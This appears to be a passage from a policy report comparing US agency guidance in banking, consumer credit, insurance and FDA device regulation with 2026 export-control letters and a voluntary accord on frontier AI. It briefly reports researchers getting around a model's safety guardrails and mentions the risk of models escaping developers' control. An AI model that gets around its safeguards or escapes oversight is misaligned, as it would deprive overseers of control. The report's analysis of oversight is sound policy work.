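The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the interagency leveraged lending guidance on 5 December 2025. They said it was overly restrictive and had significantly reduced banks' share of the market, pushing lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter" (OCC and FDIC, 2025). They also cited the failure to submit it to Congress and promised to take public comments on any replacement. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn the guidance when the law firm White & Case published *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

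Regulators are still trying to find out what happened to the loans that left the banks. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report, which found that bank lending to private credit has grown over the past decade and that insight into the market is limited. The 2013 guidance can't be the only cause of the shift, since regulators also made banks hold more capital after the 2008 crisis. But the guidance helps explain why the Fed was asking banks about private credit in 2026, since banks are the part of this market the Fed can examine.

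### Guidance that covers only some AI developers

An AI regulator could run into the same problem. If strict guidance on model testing influenced only the large American labs, customers who disliked the delays or wanted a model with fewer safeguards could turn to developers that ignore American agencies.

New AI developers couldn't take over the business as easily as investment funds took over leveraged lending. A fund mostly needs money and people who understand loans, whereas a frontier developer also needs huge amounts of computing power. But customers can switch to another existing model in an afternoon, especially if its weights are public.

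Partial coverage may also be worth less in AI than in finance. If half of all risky loans move to nonbanks, depositors still get some protection because banks hold fewer of those loans. But criminals can use a model that is able to hack into hospitals once a single developer releases it, however carefully every other lab has tested its own. The risk in such cases depends on the least careful developer whose model is good enough to do the damage.

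The loan market also suggests a partial remedy. Nonbank lenders borrow from banks, so the Fed can learn about them by questioning the banks. Similarly, AI developers that ignore guidance may still rent computers from large American cloud companies, and a regulator with authority over those companies could ask who their biggest customers are. That would not help with developers that train models on their own machines abroad.

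### The 2021 rule and the narrower powers of 2026

Banks had long complained that examiners treated guidance as law. In September 2018 the bank regulators issued a joint statement that guidance does not have the force and effect of law. Two banking trade groups then petitioned them to put the principle into a regulation, which would be harder for later officials to drop. The OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the CFPB and the credit union regulator did so in early 2021.

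Under the 2021 rule, the agencies may not bring an enforcement action because a bank departed from guidance, and examiners may not criticise a bank for "violating" it. But examiners may still cite guidance as an example of safe conduct. For instance, an examiner can write that a bank's lending limits are too loose to be safe and attach the lending guidance to show what better limits look like. The petitioners had wanted to confine matters requiring attention (MRAs) to violations of law, and the agencies refused.

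The rule seems to have changed how examiners described problems more than what they expected of banks. In November 2025, members of the House Financial Services Committee urged the regulators to withdraw the leveraged lending guidance and complained that examiners had continued to enforce it despite the GAO's finding and the rules on guidance, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). These members opposed the guidance, but their complaint is plausible because the 2021 rule did not change examiners' access or the Section 8 powers.

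The OCC and the FDIC went further in August 2026 by narrowing the powers themselves. Under their new rule, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and also has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) only for a violation of a banking law or a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause such harm. They can still point out weak policies or poor paperwork that don't meet this test, but only as suggestions, which they may not treat like MRAs. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

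Critics told the agencies that the 2008 crisis had shown regulations can't keep up with banks' changing products, and that the rule would stop examiners from acting early. The agencies answered that examiners should concentrate on the risks most likely to sink a bank, and cited Silicon Valley Bank as an example of why.

The new definition leaves less room for guidance on AI. If a bank keeps no inventory of its models, an OCC examiner now has to explain how that could materially damage the bank's finances before issuing an MRA, unless the lapse also breaks a banking law. The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule, but Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that the Fed adopted comparable standards through guidance, which a later Fed could easily reverse.

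### Car loans and credit denials

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used guidance to apply the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 ban on discrimination in lending, to newer practices. Many Americans get car loans through the dealer, who sends the application to a lender and may then raise the interest rate and keep part of the extra interest. On a five-year loan of $20,000, raising the rate from 5% to 7% costs the buyer about $1,100.

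Congress had exempted most car dealers from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's authority, so the Bureau addressed the lenders. In a March 2013 bulletin, it warned that a lender could be liable if it let dealers mark up interest rates and minority borrowers ended up paying more. It suggested capping the markups or paying dealers a flat fee. That December, Ally Financial agreed to pay $98 million to settle a case that the Bureau and the Justice Department had brought on this theory, which gave other lenders a strong reason to take the bulletin seriously.

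In December 2017 the GAO concluded that the bulletin was a rule under the CRA. Congress then passed a resolution cancelling it, by 51 votes to 47 in the Senate, and President Trump signed it in May 2018, five years after the Bureau had published the bulletin. This was the first time Congress had cancelled guidance that an agency had not submitted to it. Lenders still had to obey the 1974 act.

The Bureau's later guidance on algorithms relied on a more specific duty. Under the act and its regulation, a lender that rejects an applicant must be ready to give specific reasons. In a May 2022 circular, the Bureau explained that this duty has no exception for complicated algorithms. A lender that can't work out why its model rejected someone can't meet the duty, however accurate the model is.

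In a September 2023 circular, the Bureau said that lenders must give their real reasons and not just tick the closest box on the Bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons for rejection. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

These circulars show how guidance can apply an old statute to new technology. The duty to explain already existed and applied to every kind of lender, so the Bureau only had to say that using AI did not remove it. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 documents, including both circulars. The duty remains, and a rejected applicant can still sue over it, but lenders have less reason to expect the Bureau to support either side. In August 2026 seven federal agencies also rescinded a 2022 document that had encouraged lenders to offer special credit programmes to underserved communities,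 according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026).

### The insurance bulletin

States are the main regulators of insurance in the United States, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin on AI, a template that each state's regulator can issue under its own authority. Maryland's commissioner, Kathleen Birrane, called it "an interpretive bulletin", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. The bulletin reminds insurers that existing laws, such as bans on unfair trade practices, apply to decisions made with AI, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery (2024) explains.

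The regulators also describe what they expect to see if they investigate. Insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, test their models for errors and unfair discrimination, and keep good records, according to Holland & Knight (2025). An insurer that buys a model should check the supplier and, where appropriate, write audit rights into the contract.

By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own regulations or guidance on the subject, according to NAIC (2026). The other 22 states had neither. Twenty of the 24 states adopted the bulletin in 2024, much faster than most state legislatures could have acted, but only four have adopted it since.

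These numbers count regulators, not insurers, so they don't show whether any company tests its models better than before. To learn more, twelve states began piloting questions in March 2026 for examining how insurers use AI, which the NAIC hoped to adopt at its autumn meeting, according to its committee minutes. Going beyond guidance is more contentious. Hilton (2025), in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, found commissioners divided over whether to write a model law, which would need a vote in each state's legislature.

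### What frontier AI lacks

Frontier AI resembles banking in that a few large companies account for most of the activity and can afford compliance staff. But no lab needs a charter to operate or federal insurance to attract customers, so a regulator has nothing comparable to withhold. Without that leverage, the ratings that make guidance hard for banks to ignore would have much less effect.

Access would be easier to provide. Anthropic's promise of early access lets officials test a model before release, but a bank examiner can also read internal documents, such as an employee's memo warning that the tests were inadequate. The resident evaluators proposed in the draft SAFE AI Act could come closer to that level of access. A small team could cover all the frontier labs because there are so few, but the government would have to compete with the labs to hire people who understand the models.

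The labs also have no general duty like the one in Section 8. Bank regulators can act against an imprudent practice before anyone loses money, and they can draw on generations of bad loans to judge what is imprudent. Debt of six times earnings is a crude marker, but loan officers know roughly how often borrowers with that much debt fail. Nobody has a comparable record linking a model's score on a hacking test to the number of hospitals that criminals will attack using the model. If Congress banned "unsafe or unsound" AI development, the regulator would still have to work out what the phrase meant.

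The wording would have to differ from banking law by counting harm to people outside the company. A bank that makes reckless loans usually loses its own money, so examiners are partly protecting the bank from itself, and the 2026 definition counts only harm to the bank or the insurance fund. A lab can release a dangerous model and stay profitable while other people suffer the damage. A regulator that borrowed the bank standard unchanged would have no reason to intervene in that case.

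Until Congress writes such a duty, financial regulators have some indirect influence over frontier labs through the banks and insurers that buy their models. A large bank can refuse to buy unless the developer shows how it tested the model, and SR 11-7 gave the bank a good reason to insist. The 2026 guidance still discusses checking suppliers' models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it gives banks no comparable reason to question the frontier labs.

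## The record in health

The FDA can keep a medical device off the market until the company shows that the device meets the legal standard, whereas bank regulators mostly supervise companies already in business. This gives the FDA's guidance a different kind of force. The agency has also published guidance on software since 1987, through several generations of computing.

### Approval as leverage

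A company generally can't sell a medical device in the United States until the FDA has cleared or approved it, although simple products such as tongue depressors are mostly exempt. Most other devices go through 510(k) review, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. If a company skips a required review, the FDA can ask a court to seize the product or stop its sale.

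The FDA uses guidance to explain what an application should contain and how its reviewers will judge it. The FDA accepts other approaches that satisfy the law, but a company takes a risk by trying one.

Suppose a company makes software that spots bleeding on brain scans, and FDA guidance recommends testing such software on scans from several hospitals. The company could submit results from one hospital and argue that they are enough, but if the reviewer disagrees, the review stops until the company supplies more. Most companies would test on scans from several hospitals first, because the extra testing might cost $500,000, while a three-month delay to a product that would earn $2 million a month costs $6 million.

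### The FDA's procedure for guidance

The FDA follows a stricter procedure for guidance than the APA requires. Congress told it in 1997 to involve the public, and in 2000 the agency put the details into a regulation, 21 CFR 10.115.

The FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019) divides guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers the agency's first interpretation of a legal requirement, changes that are more than minor, complex science and highly controversial subjects. The FDA normally publishes a Level 1 document as a draft, invites comments, reviews them and issues a final version. It can skip the draft if it decides that taking comments first is "not feasible or appropriate", but it must then invite comments when it publishes the document. Level 2 covers existing practices and minor changes, which the FDA can put into effect at once.

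The regulation also requires each guidance document to state prominently that it is nonbinding. A document can't use words like "must" or "required" except to describe a legal requirement. The FDA may not announce new expectations to the industry in a speech or press release. A company that thinks a reviewer is treating guidance as binding can complain to the reviewer's supervisor and then to an ombudsman.

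FDA staff may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. This limit might make FDA guidance easier to challenge in the Fifth Circuit, which treated the EEOC's hiring guidance as final agency action partly because staff had to follow it.

The procedure is less demanding than notice-and-comment rulemaking. The FDA has to review comments but not answer them, and the regulation sets no deadline for finalizing a draft.

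### The software policy that stayed a draft

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Kim (2026) recounts in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that its maker had reused software from an older machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. Partly in response to such deaths, the FDA published a draft policy on software in 1987 and updated it in 1989. The agency treated software inside a device as part of the device, and some stand-alone medical programs as devices themselves. It planned to exempt programs whose output a competent person would check before it affected a patient.

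Critics doubted that the 1976 medical device statute fitted software. Vincent Brannigan, a professor at the University of Maryland, told Congress in 1986 that FDA officials were treating software as "some kind of new bedpan". He accepted that the statute covered software built into a machine, but not that it covered a program that only evaluates information about a patient.

The FDA never finalised the policy. The agency relied on the draft for eighteen years and withdrew it in 2005 without replacing it, according to Cortez's *The Mobile Health Revolution* (2014). The withdrawal left companies "somewhat in the dark" about when software counted as a device, according to *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'* (BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report).

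Smartphones brought the FDA back to the subject, and in July 2011 it published draft guidance on mobile medical apps, which it finalised in September 2013. The guidance sorted apps into three groups. The FDA would regulate an app that controlled an insulin pump, because the app turned the phone into part of a medical device. It would generally leave alone low-risk apps that might technically be devices, such as those that coach patients in managing a long-term illness. Apps in the third group, such as electronic copies of medical textbooks, were not devices.

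### Cortez and the case for flexibility

Cortez saw the 2013 guidance as a repeat of the FDA's earlier mistake. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* uses the FDA's software draft as a case study to warn that tentative policies can outlive their usefulness, because agencies tend not to revisit a subject until a tragedy forces them to. The FDA relied on the draft while software became more important to patients' safety every year. Cortez adds that more recent radiation accidents had causes similar to those of the 1980s accidents.

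The FDA dropped the policy because officials had decided that a single policy for all medical software was impractical when the technology was becoming more complex so quickly, according to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*. A legislative rule from 1989 would have had the same problem and been harder to change.

Device makers also had binding duties throughout this period. A radiation machine needed the FDA's permission before sale whatever happened to the draft policy, and since 1997 an FDA regulation has required makers of many devices to validate their software. The lack of a policy mattered most to companies with stand-alone programs, because they couldn't tell whether they needed permission.

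Others want the FDA to be more flexible. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, thinks regulation must often be as creative as the technology. He cites a 2018 policy that let developers of genetic tests check their results against recognised databases, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Lessons Learned from the FDA's Regulation of Emerging Technologies*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants guidance under which the FDA would hold back from enforcement against medical software companies that told it more about their products.

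Cortez offers the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as an example of a better approach than the FDA's. The FCC began with informal warnings about the internet and later made binding rules. It has since repealed its net neutrality rules, restored them and lost them in court, so binding rules did not produce a stable policy either.

Still, flexibility does little to justify the FDA's record after 2005, because the agency took six years to publish even draft guidance on mobile apps.

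### Congress writes exclusions into the statute

In December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device through section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act. These included programs that run a hospital's administration, encourage a healthy lifestyle or store patient records. The FDA had already said in guidance that it would not regulate many such products. A later commissioner could have withdrawn that guidance, but only Congress can repeal the exclusions.

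The most disputed exclusion covers some clinical decision support, software that helps a doctor decide what to do. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published studies, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely mainly on the software. The last criterion resembles the exemption in the 1987 draft for programs that a competent person would check.

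A hospital program that lists three possible antibiotics and shows the doctor the studies supporting each one probably meets all four criteria. A neural network that analyzes an X-ray and reports a fracture fails the first criterion, even if it includes a clear explanation of its result.

The FDA published its first drafts on the new exclusions in 2017 but did not finalise its decision-support guidance until September 2022, nearly six years after the statute. Under its narrow reading of the exclusion, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, or a score for a patient's risk of a disease, would usually still be a device. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. RAPS, a regulatory affairs society, reported that Gottlieb also thought the FDA's approach could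 conflict with what Congress intended, and warned that it might keep useful AI tools out of electronic medical records.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance. The agency now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It didn't ask for comments first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes that were more than minor. On 7 January the FDA withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of software.

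Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in how the FDA regulates digital health. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation, because many of the old policies remain. Covington's reading is more convincing for image-reading AI, which still fails the first statutory criterion regardless of FDA guidance.

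The revision gives companies less security than the statute does. If the FDA declines to enforce the law against a product, the agency still considers it a device, and a later commissioner could start enforcing. A company whose product falls within the statutory exclusion can defend itself in court, where, since *Loper Bright*, the judge decides what the four criteria mean.

### AI devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Companies received only ten authorisations for such devices in the decade after 1995, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. About three quarters of the listed devices are for radiology, such as software that marks possible tumours on a scan.

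IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* breaks the entries down by route.

| Route | AI devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

Kim considers the 510(k) figure evidence of failure. The route lets a company rely on a predicate device's record instead of fully proving that its own device is safe and effective. Kim thinks that makes little sense for machine learning, because two programs with the same purpose can learn quite different things from their data. Kim would prefer the FDA to regulate medical AI as it regulates drugs, or through a new centre dedicated to medical AI.

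This criticism is fair about the design of the route but probably understates how much the FDA checks. The agency can ask for performance data, including clinical data, before it accepts that a device with new technology is equivalent to an old one. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that every device on the list went through a review of its overall safety and effectiveness, including whether its studies suited its intended use. The 96% figure reflects only the route companies took, not the quality of their evidence.

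In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what an application for AI-enabled device software should contain. It recommends describing the data used to train and test the model, reporting performance for different groups of patients, and explaining how the company will monitor the device after release. FDA drafts carry a notice that they are not for implementation, but developers have good reason to read this one because it shows what reviewers are likely to ask.

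Kim worries that the FDA is moving its scrutiny from before sale to afterwards. In 2015 guidance, the agency openly linked checks after sale to collecting less data beforehand. This works only if the agency notices problems in use and acts on them quickly, and Kim thinks its record on both is poor.

None of the authorised devices uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist. The FDA's list can't reliably confirm this, because the agency finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms and is still working out how to tag devices built on such models. The agency expects more of these devices. Every five years, the FDA and the device industry negotiate review goals in exchange for industry fees. Their June 2026 draft for 2028 to 2032 is the first to mention generative and agentic AI, according to Innolitics, a consultancy.

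### Pre-approved software changes

A company can retrain an AI model whenever it has new data, but device law assumes that products change slowly. FDA regulations require a new 510(k) application if a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. McCarty (2023) reported in *FDA draft guidance for AI change control shifts workload to initial premarket* that developers kept returning to the agency for seemingly modest updates.

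Suppose a company wants to retrain its X-ray software every three months, and each new version differs enough to need clearance. The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. The next version would be due about when the FDA cleared the previous one.

In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it plans to make to its software and how it will test them. For instance, it might commit to releasing a retrained version only if the software still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of test scans. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make changes that follow it without applying again. Congress authorised these plans by statute in December 2022.

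Guidance wasn't enough because the law already required manufacturers to apply again for certain changes to their devices. For devices with premarket approval, the statute requires a further application for most changes that affect safety or effectiveness. For 510(k) devices, a legislative rule imposes a similar duty. The FDA could use guidance to explain which software changes count as significant, as it did in 2017, but it couldn't call a major retraining insignificant just because another review would be inconvenient. Even if the FDA had promised not to enforce the duty, manufacturers would still have been legally bound by it.

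The FDA could approve some change plans one device at a time before the 2022 statute gave it a general power to do so. In 2020 it authorised heart-ultrasound software with a change plan through the De Novo route, where it can set conditions for a new type of device.

The FDA ran into the same limit with a pilot programme that began in 2017. It tried vetting software companies for good practice so that their individual products could face less review. Cortez, in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, describes this as a move from regulating products to regulating firms. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

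After Congress authorised change plans, guidance became useful again. The FDA published a draft for AI devices in April 2023, about three months after the statute, and a final version in December 2024. The law firm King & Spalding found the two versions largely consistent. The device lawyer Brad Thompson told McCarty that the draft greatly increased the burden on developers to plan ahead, but that many might accept this to avoid repeated applications.

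### The laboratory tests

The FDA's most serious recent defeat concerned the power to regulate laboratory-developed tests, which it had claimed for decades but rarely used. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and performs itself, such as a genetic test for cancer risk. A test kit, by contrast, is sold by a manufacturer to many laboratories and is plainly a device.

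The FDA held that the 1976 device statute covered laboratories' own tests, but that it would generally not enforce the statute against them. It didn't state this position publicly until the 1990s. In the agency's view, thousands of tests were therefore on the market without required authorisation, and the laboratories depended on the agency choosing not to enforce the law.

In 2014 the FDA tried to end this arrangement by publishing draft guidance under which it would gradually start enforcing device requirements. Laboratories objected, and in 2016 the FDA decided not to finalise the draft. In August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would not require review of these tests unless it first made a legislative rule. The Biden administration reversed that policy in 2021. Congress considered but did not pass the VALID Act, which would have created a new system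 for diagnostic tests.

The FDA then turned to rulemaking. It argued that laboratory tests had become more complex since 1976 and that large companies now ran many of them for patients across the country. Its final rule of 6 May 2024 added ten words to the definition of a diagnostic product: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory." The agency planned to phase out its general policy of non-enforcement over four years, while keeping parts of it for tests already on sale. It estimated that the rule would cost more than $1 billion a year.

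The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued. On 31 March 2025, about five weeks before the first requirements were due to apply, Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas vacated the whole rule. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) notes that the judge cited *Loper Bright* in finding that the FDA had no statutory authority to regulate these tests as devices.

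The judge started with the statute's text, which defines a device as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine" or similar article. The judge read this list as covering physical products, whereas a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform using such products. By the same logic, a scalpel is a device but an operation isn't. The FDA had argued that a test's instruments, chemicals and other parts together form a "system" that counts as a device, but the judge did not accept that combining devices makes the service a device.

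Other parts of the law supported the same conclusion. In 1988 Congress had passed a separate statute on the quality of clinical laboratories, administered by the agency now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. The judge thought Congress was unlikely to have created that system if the FDA already regulated every test a laboratory developed. The FDA's long silence after 1976 and Congress's later debates over new legislation also counted against the FDA's reading.

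The FDA did not appeal. On 19 September 2025 it restored the old text of the regulation, as AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reported.

### Claiming a long-unused power

The ruling shows the risk to agencies of holding a power in reserve. The ATF's long history of regulating unfinished gun parts helped it in the ghost-gun case, but the FDA had long said that it could act without doing so. Laboratories had decades to build a business around the absence of regulation, which made the eventual rule look both new and expensive.

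However, the FDA might not have kept this power even if it had used it earlier. If these tests are not devices, regulating them in 1980 would not have changed that. The FDA might have lost sooner, and Congress would then have had four more decades to decide whether it wanted federal review of the tests.

An untested claim of authority can still influence companies. A laboratory in 2010 had some reason to keep good evidence for its tests in case the FDA began to enforce its claim. The agency could keep that influence only as long as nobody forced a court to decide, and when it tried to use the power fully, it lost both the rule and the influence. The decision doesn't bind other judges, but the FDA didn't appeal, so another attempt is unlikely without new legislation.

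The 2016 Cures Act narrowed the FDA's authority over software by excluding certain "software functions" from the definition of a device, but it made the remaining authority much easier to defend. The ruling might also seem to threaten that authority, since software, like a laboratory service, is not a physical article. But Congress would have had no reason to exclude some software functions if the definition covered no software.

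### What transfers to frontier AI

Because device law depends on intended use, a developer can usually sell a general-purpose chatbot that discusses rashes without seeking the FDA's authorisation. The agency judges intended use mainly by what the company claims and how it designs and markets the product. If the developer sold the same model as a tool for diagnosing skin cancer, it would probably need authorisation. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that even low-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its labelling or functions suggest using it for clinical decisions.

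The FDA has no power to require testing of a frontier model for hacking ability or for the risk that it escapes its developer's control. Even if a hospital tool built on the model needed clearance, reviewers would assess only whether the tool worked safely for patients.

Its methods would be more useful to a regulator with the power to approve frontier models, but Congress would have to choose the approval standard carefully. Under a test like substantial equivalence, each model could win approval because it was only slightly more capable than the last. If every model solved 20% more problems on a hacking test than its predecessor, the tenth successor would solve about six times as many as the original.

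Change plans would also be harder to write for frontier models. The maker of X-ray software can say in advance that retraining should improve its detection of fractures, but a frontier developer often learns what a new model can do only by testing it after training. A plan could cover routine updates to a released model, with a fresh review if tests found a new dangerous ability, but regulators couldn't sensibly use one to approve the next generation of models in advance.

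The FDA may still affect frontier developers through their customers. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's language model has to show that the tool works, and that evidence may no longer hold if the developer changes the model. The company would need a fixed version of the model, or at least warning of changes and time to test them. Developers that want to sell to medical companies would have a commercial reason to provide this, even though no FDA rule or guidance document applies to them directly.

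## The 2026 export-control letters and voluntary framework

In June and July 2026, federal officials decided when Anthropic and OpenAI could offer their newest models to the public, even though Congress has given no agency the power to keep frontier models off the market the way the FDA can with medical devices. The officials relied on a 2018 export statute and on requests that were officially voluntary.

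### Four weeks in June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, so that officials could test its hacking ability and help choose "trusted partners" for early access. The Center for American Progress points out that the order expressly did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

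Anthropic had let only the government and a few dozen companies test Mythos 5. In early June, after giving the government a preview, it released Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails.

Within days, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the guardrails. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it.

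Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including American customers.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day and released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it.

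Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI might have agreed to a staged release anyway, since it said it was helping develop a repeatable process for future models. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in one evening. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), openly acknowledged that pressure at a House hearing in July. Asked what would make the next lab cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's process, S&P Global (2026) reported.

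### The unpublished framework and the September accord

On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle how the voluntary process would work. The administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about this. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

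Keeping the framework private removes one of the main benefits of guidance. A company that has never spoken to the FDA can still read what its reviewers expect and act on it. A small developer that can't see the AI framework can't prepare for it, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to the president's friends and critics.

The accord of 29 September is public. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Other accounts, including *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), call what the companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names almost certainly refer to the same document, because the date, the six companies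 and the four main promises match.

The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

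This structure resembles the validation and "effective challenge" that SR 11-7 expected of banks. But under the accord, the reports go to the company's own board, whereas bank examiners could enter a bank and read its validation reports.

In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four steps into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed that the accord was only a start, whereas David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

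A company that breaks these promises could in theory face an FTC deception case, like Lab A in the earlier example. President Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, and Duball noticed that the FTC was not on the list.

### The two provisions in the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually puts controlled items on a public list, which exporters check before they ship. An "is informed" letter lets BIS restrict one company's exports without first listing the item. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular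 buyers in China, and they often precede public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that Congress wrote the act broadly because policymakers wanted agencies to be able to interpret it expansively, especially for emerging technologies and competition with China. Even so, the government's earlier controls on AI software had been narrow.

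Commerce relied on two provisions in its June letter. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It mentions informing a person that a license is required, which supports the government's case. But it covers technologies identified through an interagency process, and it isn't clear that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had gone through that process. Kessler told the House committee that the letter itself had no interagency review and didn't need one.

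The second provision, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter, however, covered every foreign person in every country, so a Canadian programmer working on software for lawyers needed a license under a provision about hostile countries' military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it was concerned about. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

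### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the text travels to a server, the model runs there, and an answer comes back. The weights stay on the server. Commerce needs some part of this exchange to count as an export of a controlled item.

The regulations define an export mainly as sending or taking an item out of the country. They also cover a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export because it is treated as an export to that person's own country. An American engineer who shows a visiting foreign colleague the controlled design of a jet engine may therefore need a license, even if the drawings stay in the United States.

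Someone using a chatbot sees much less than that colleague. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology that a person never sees. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

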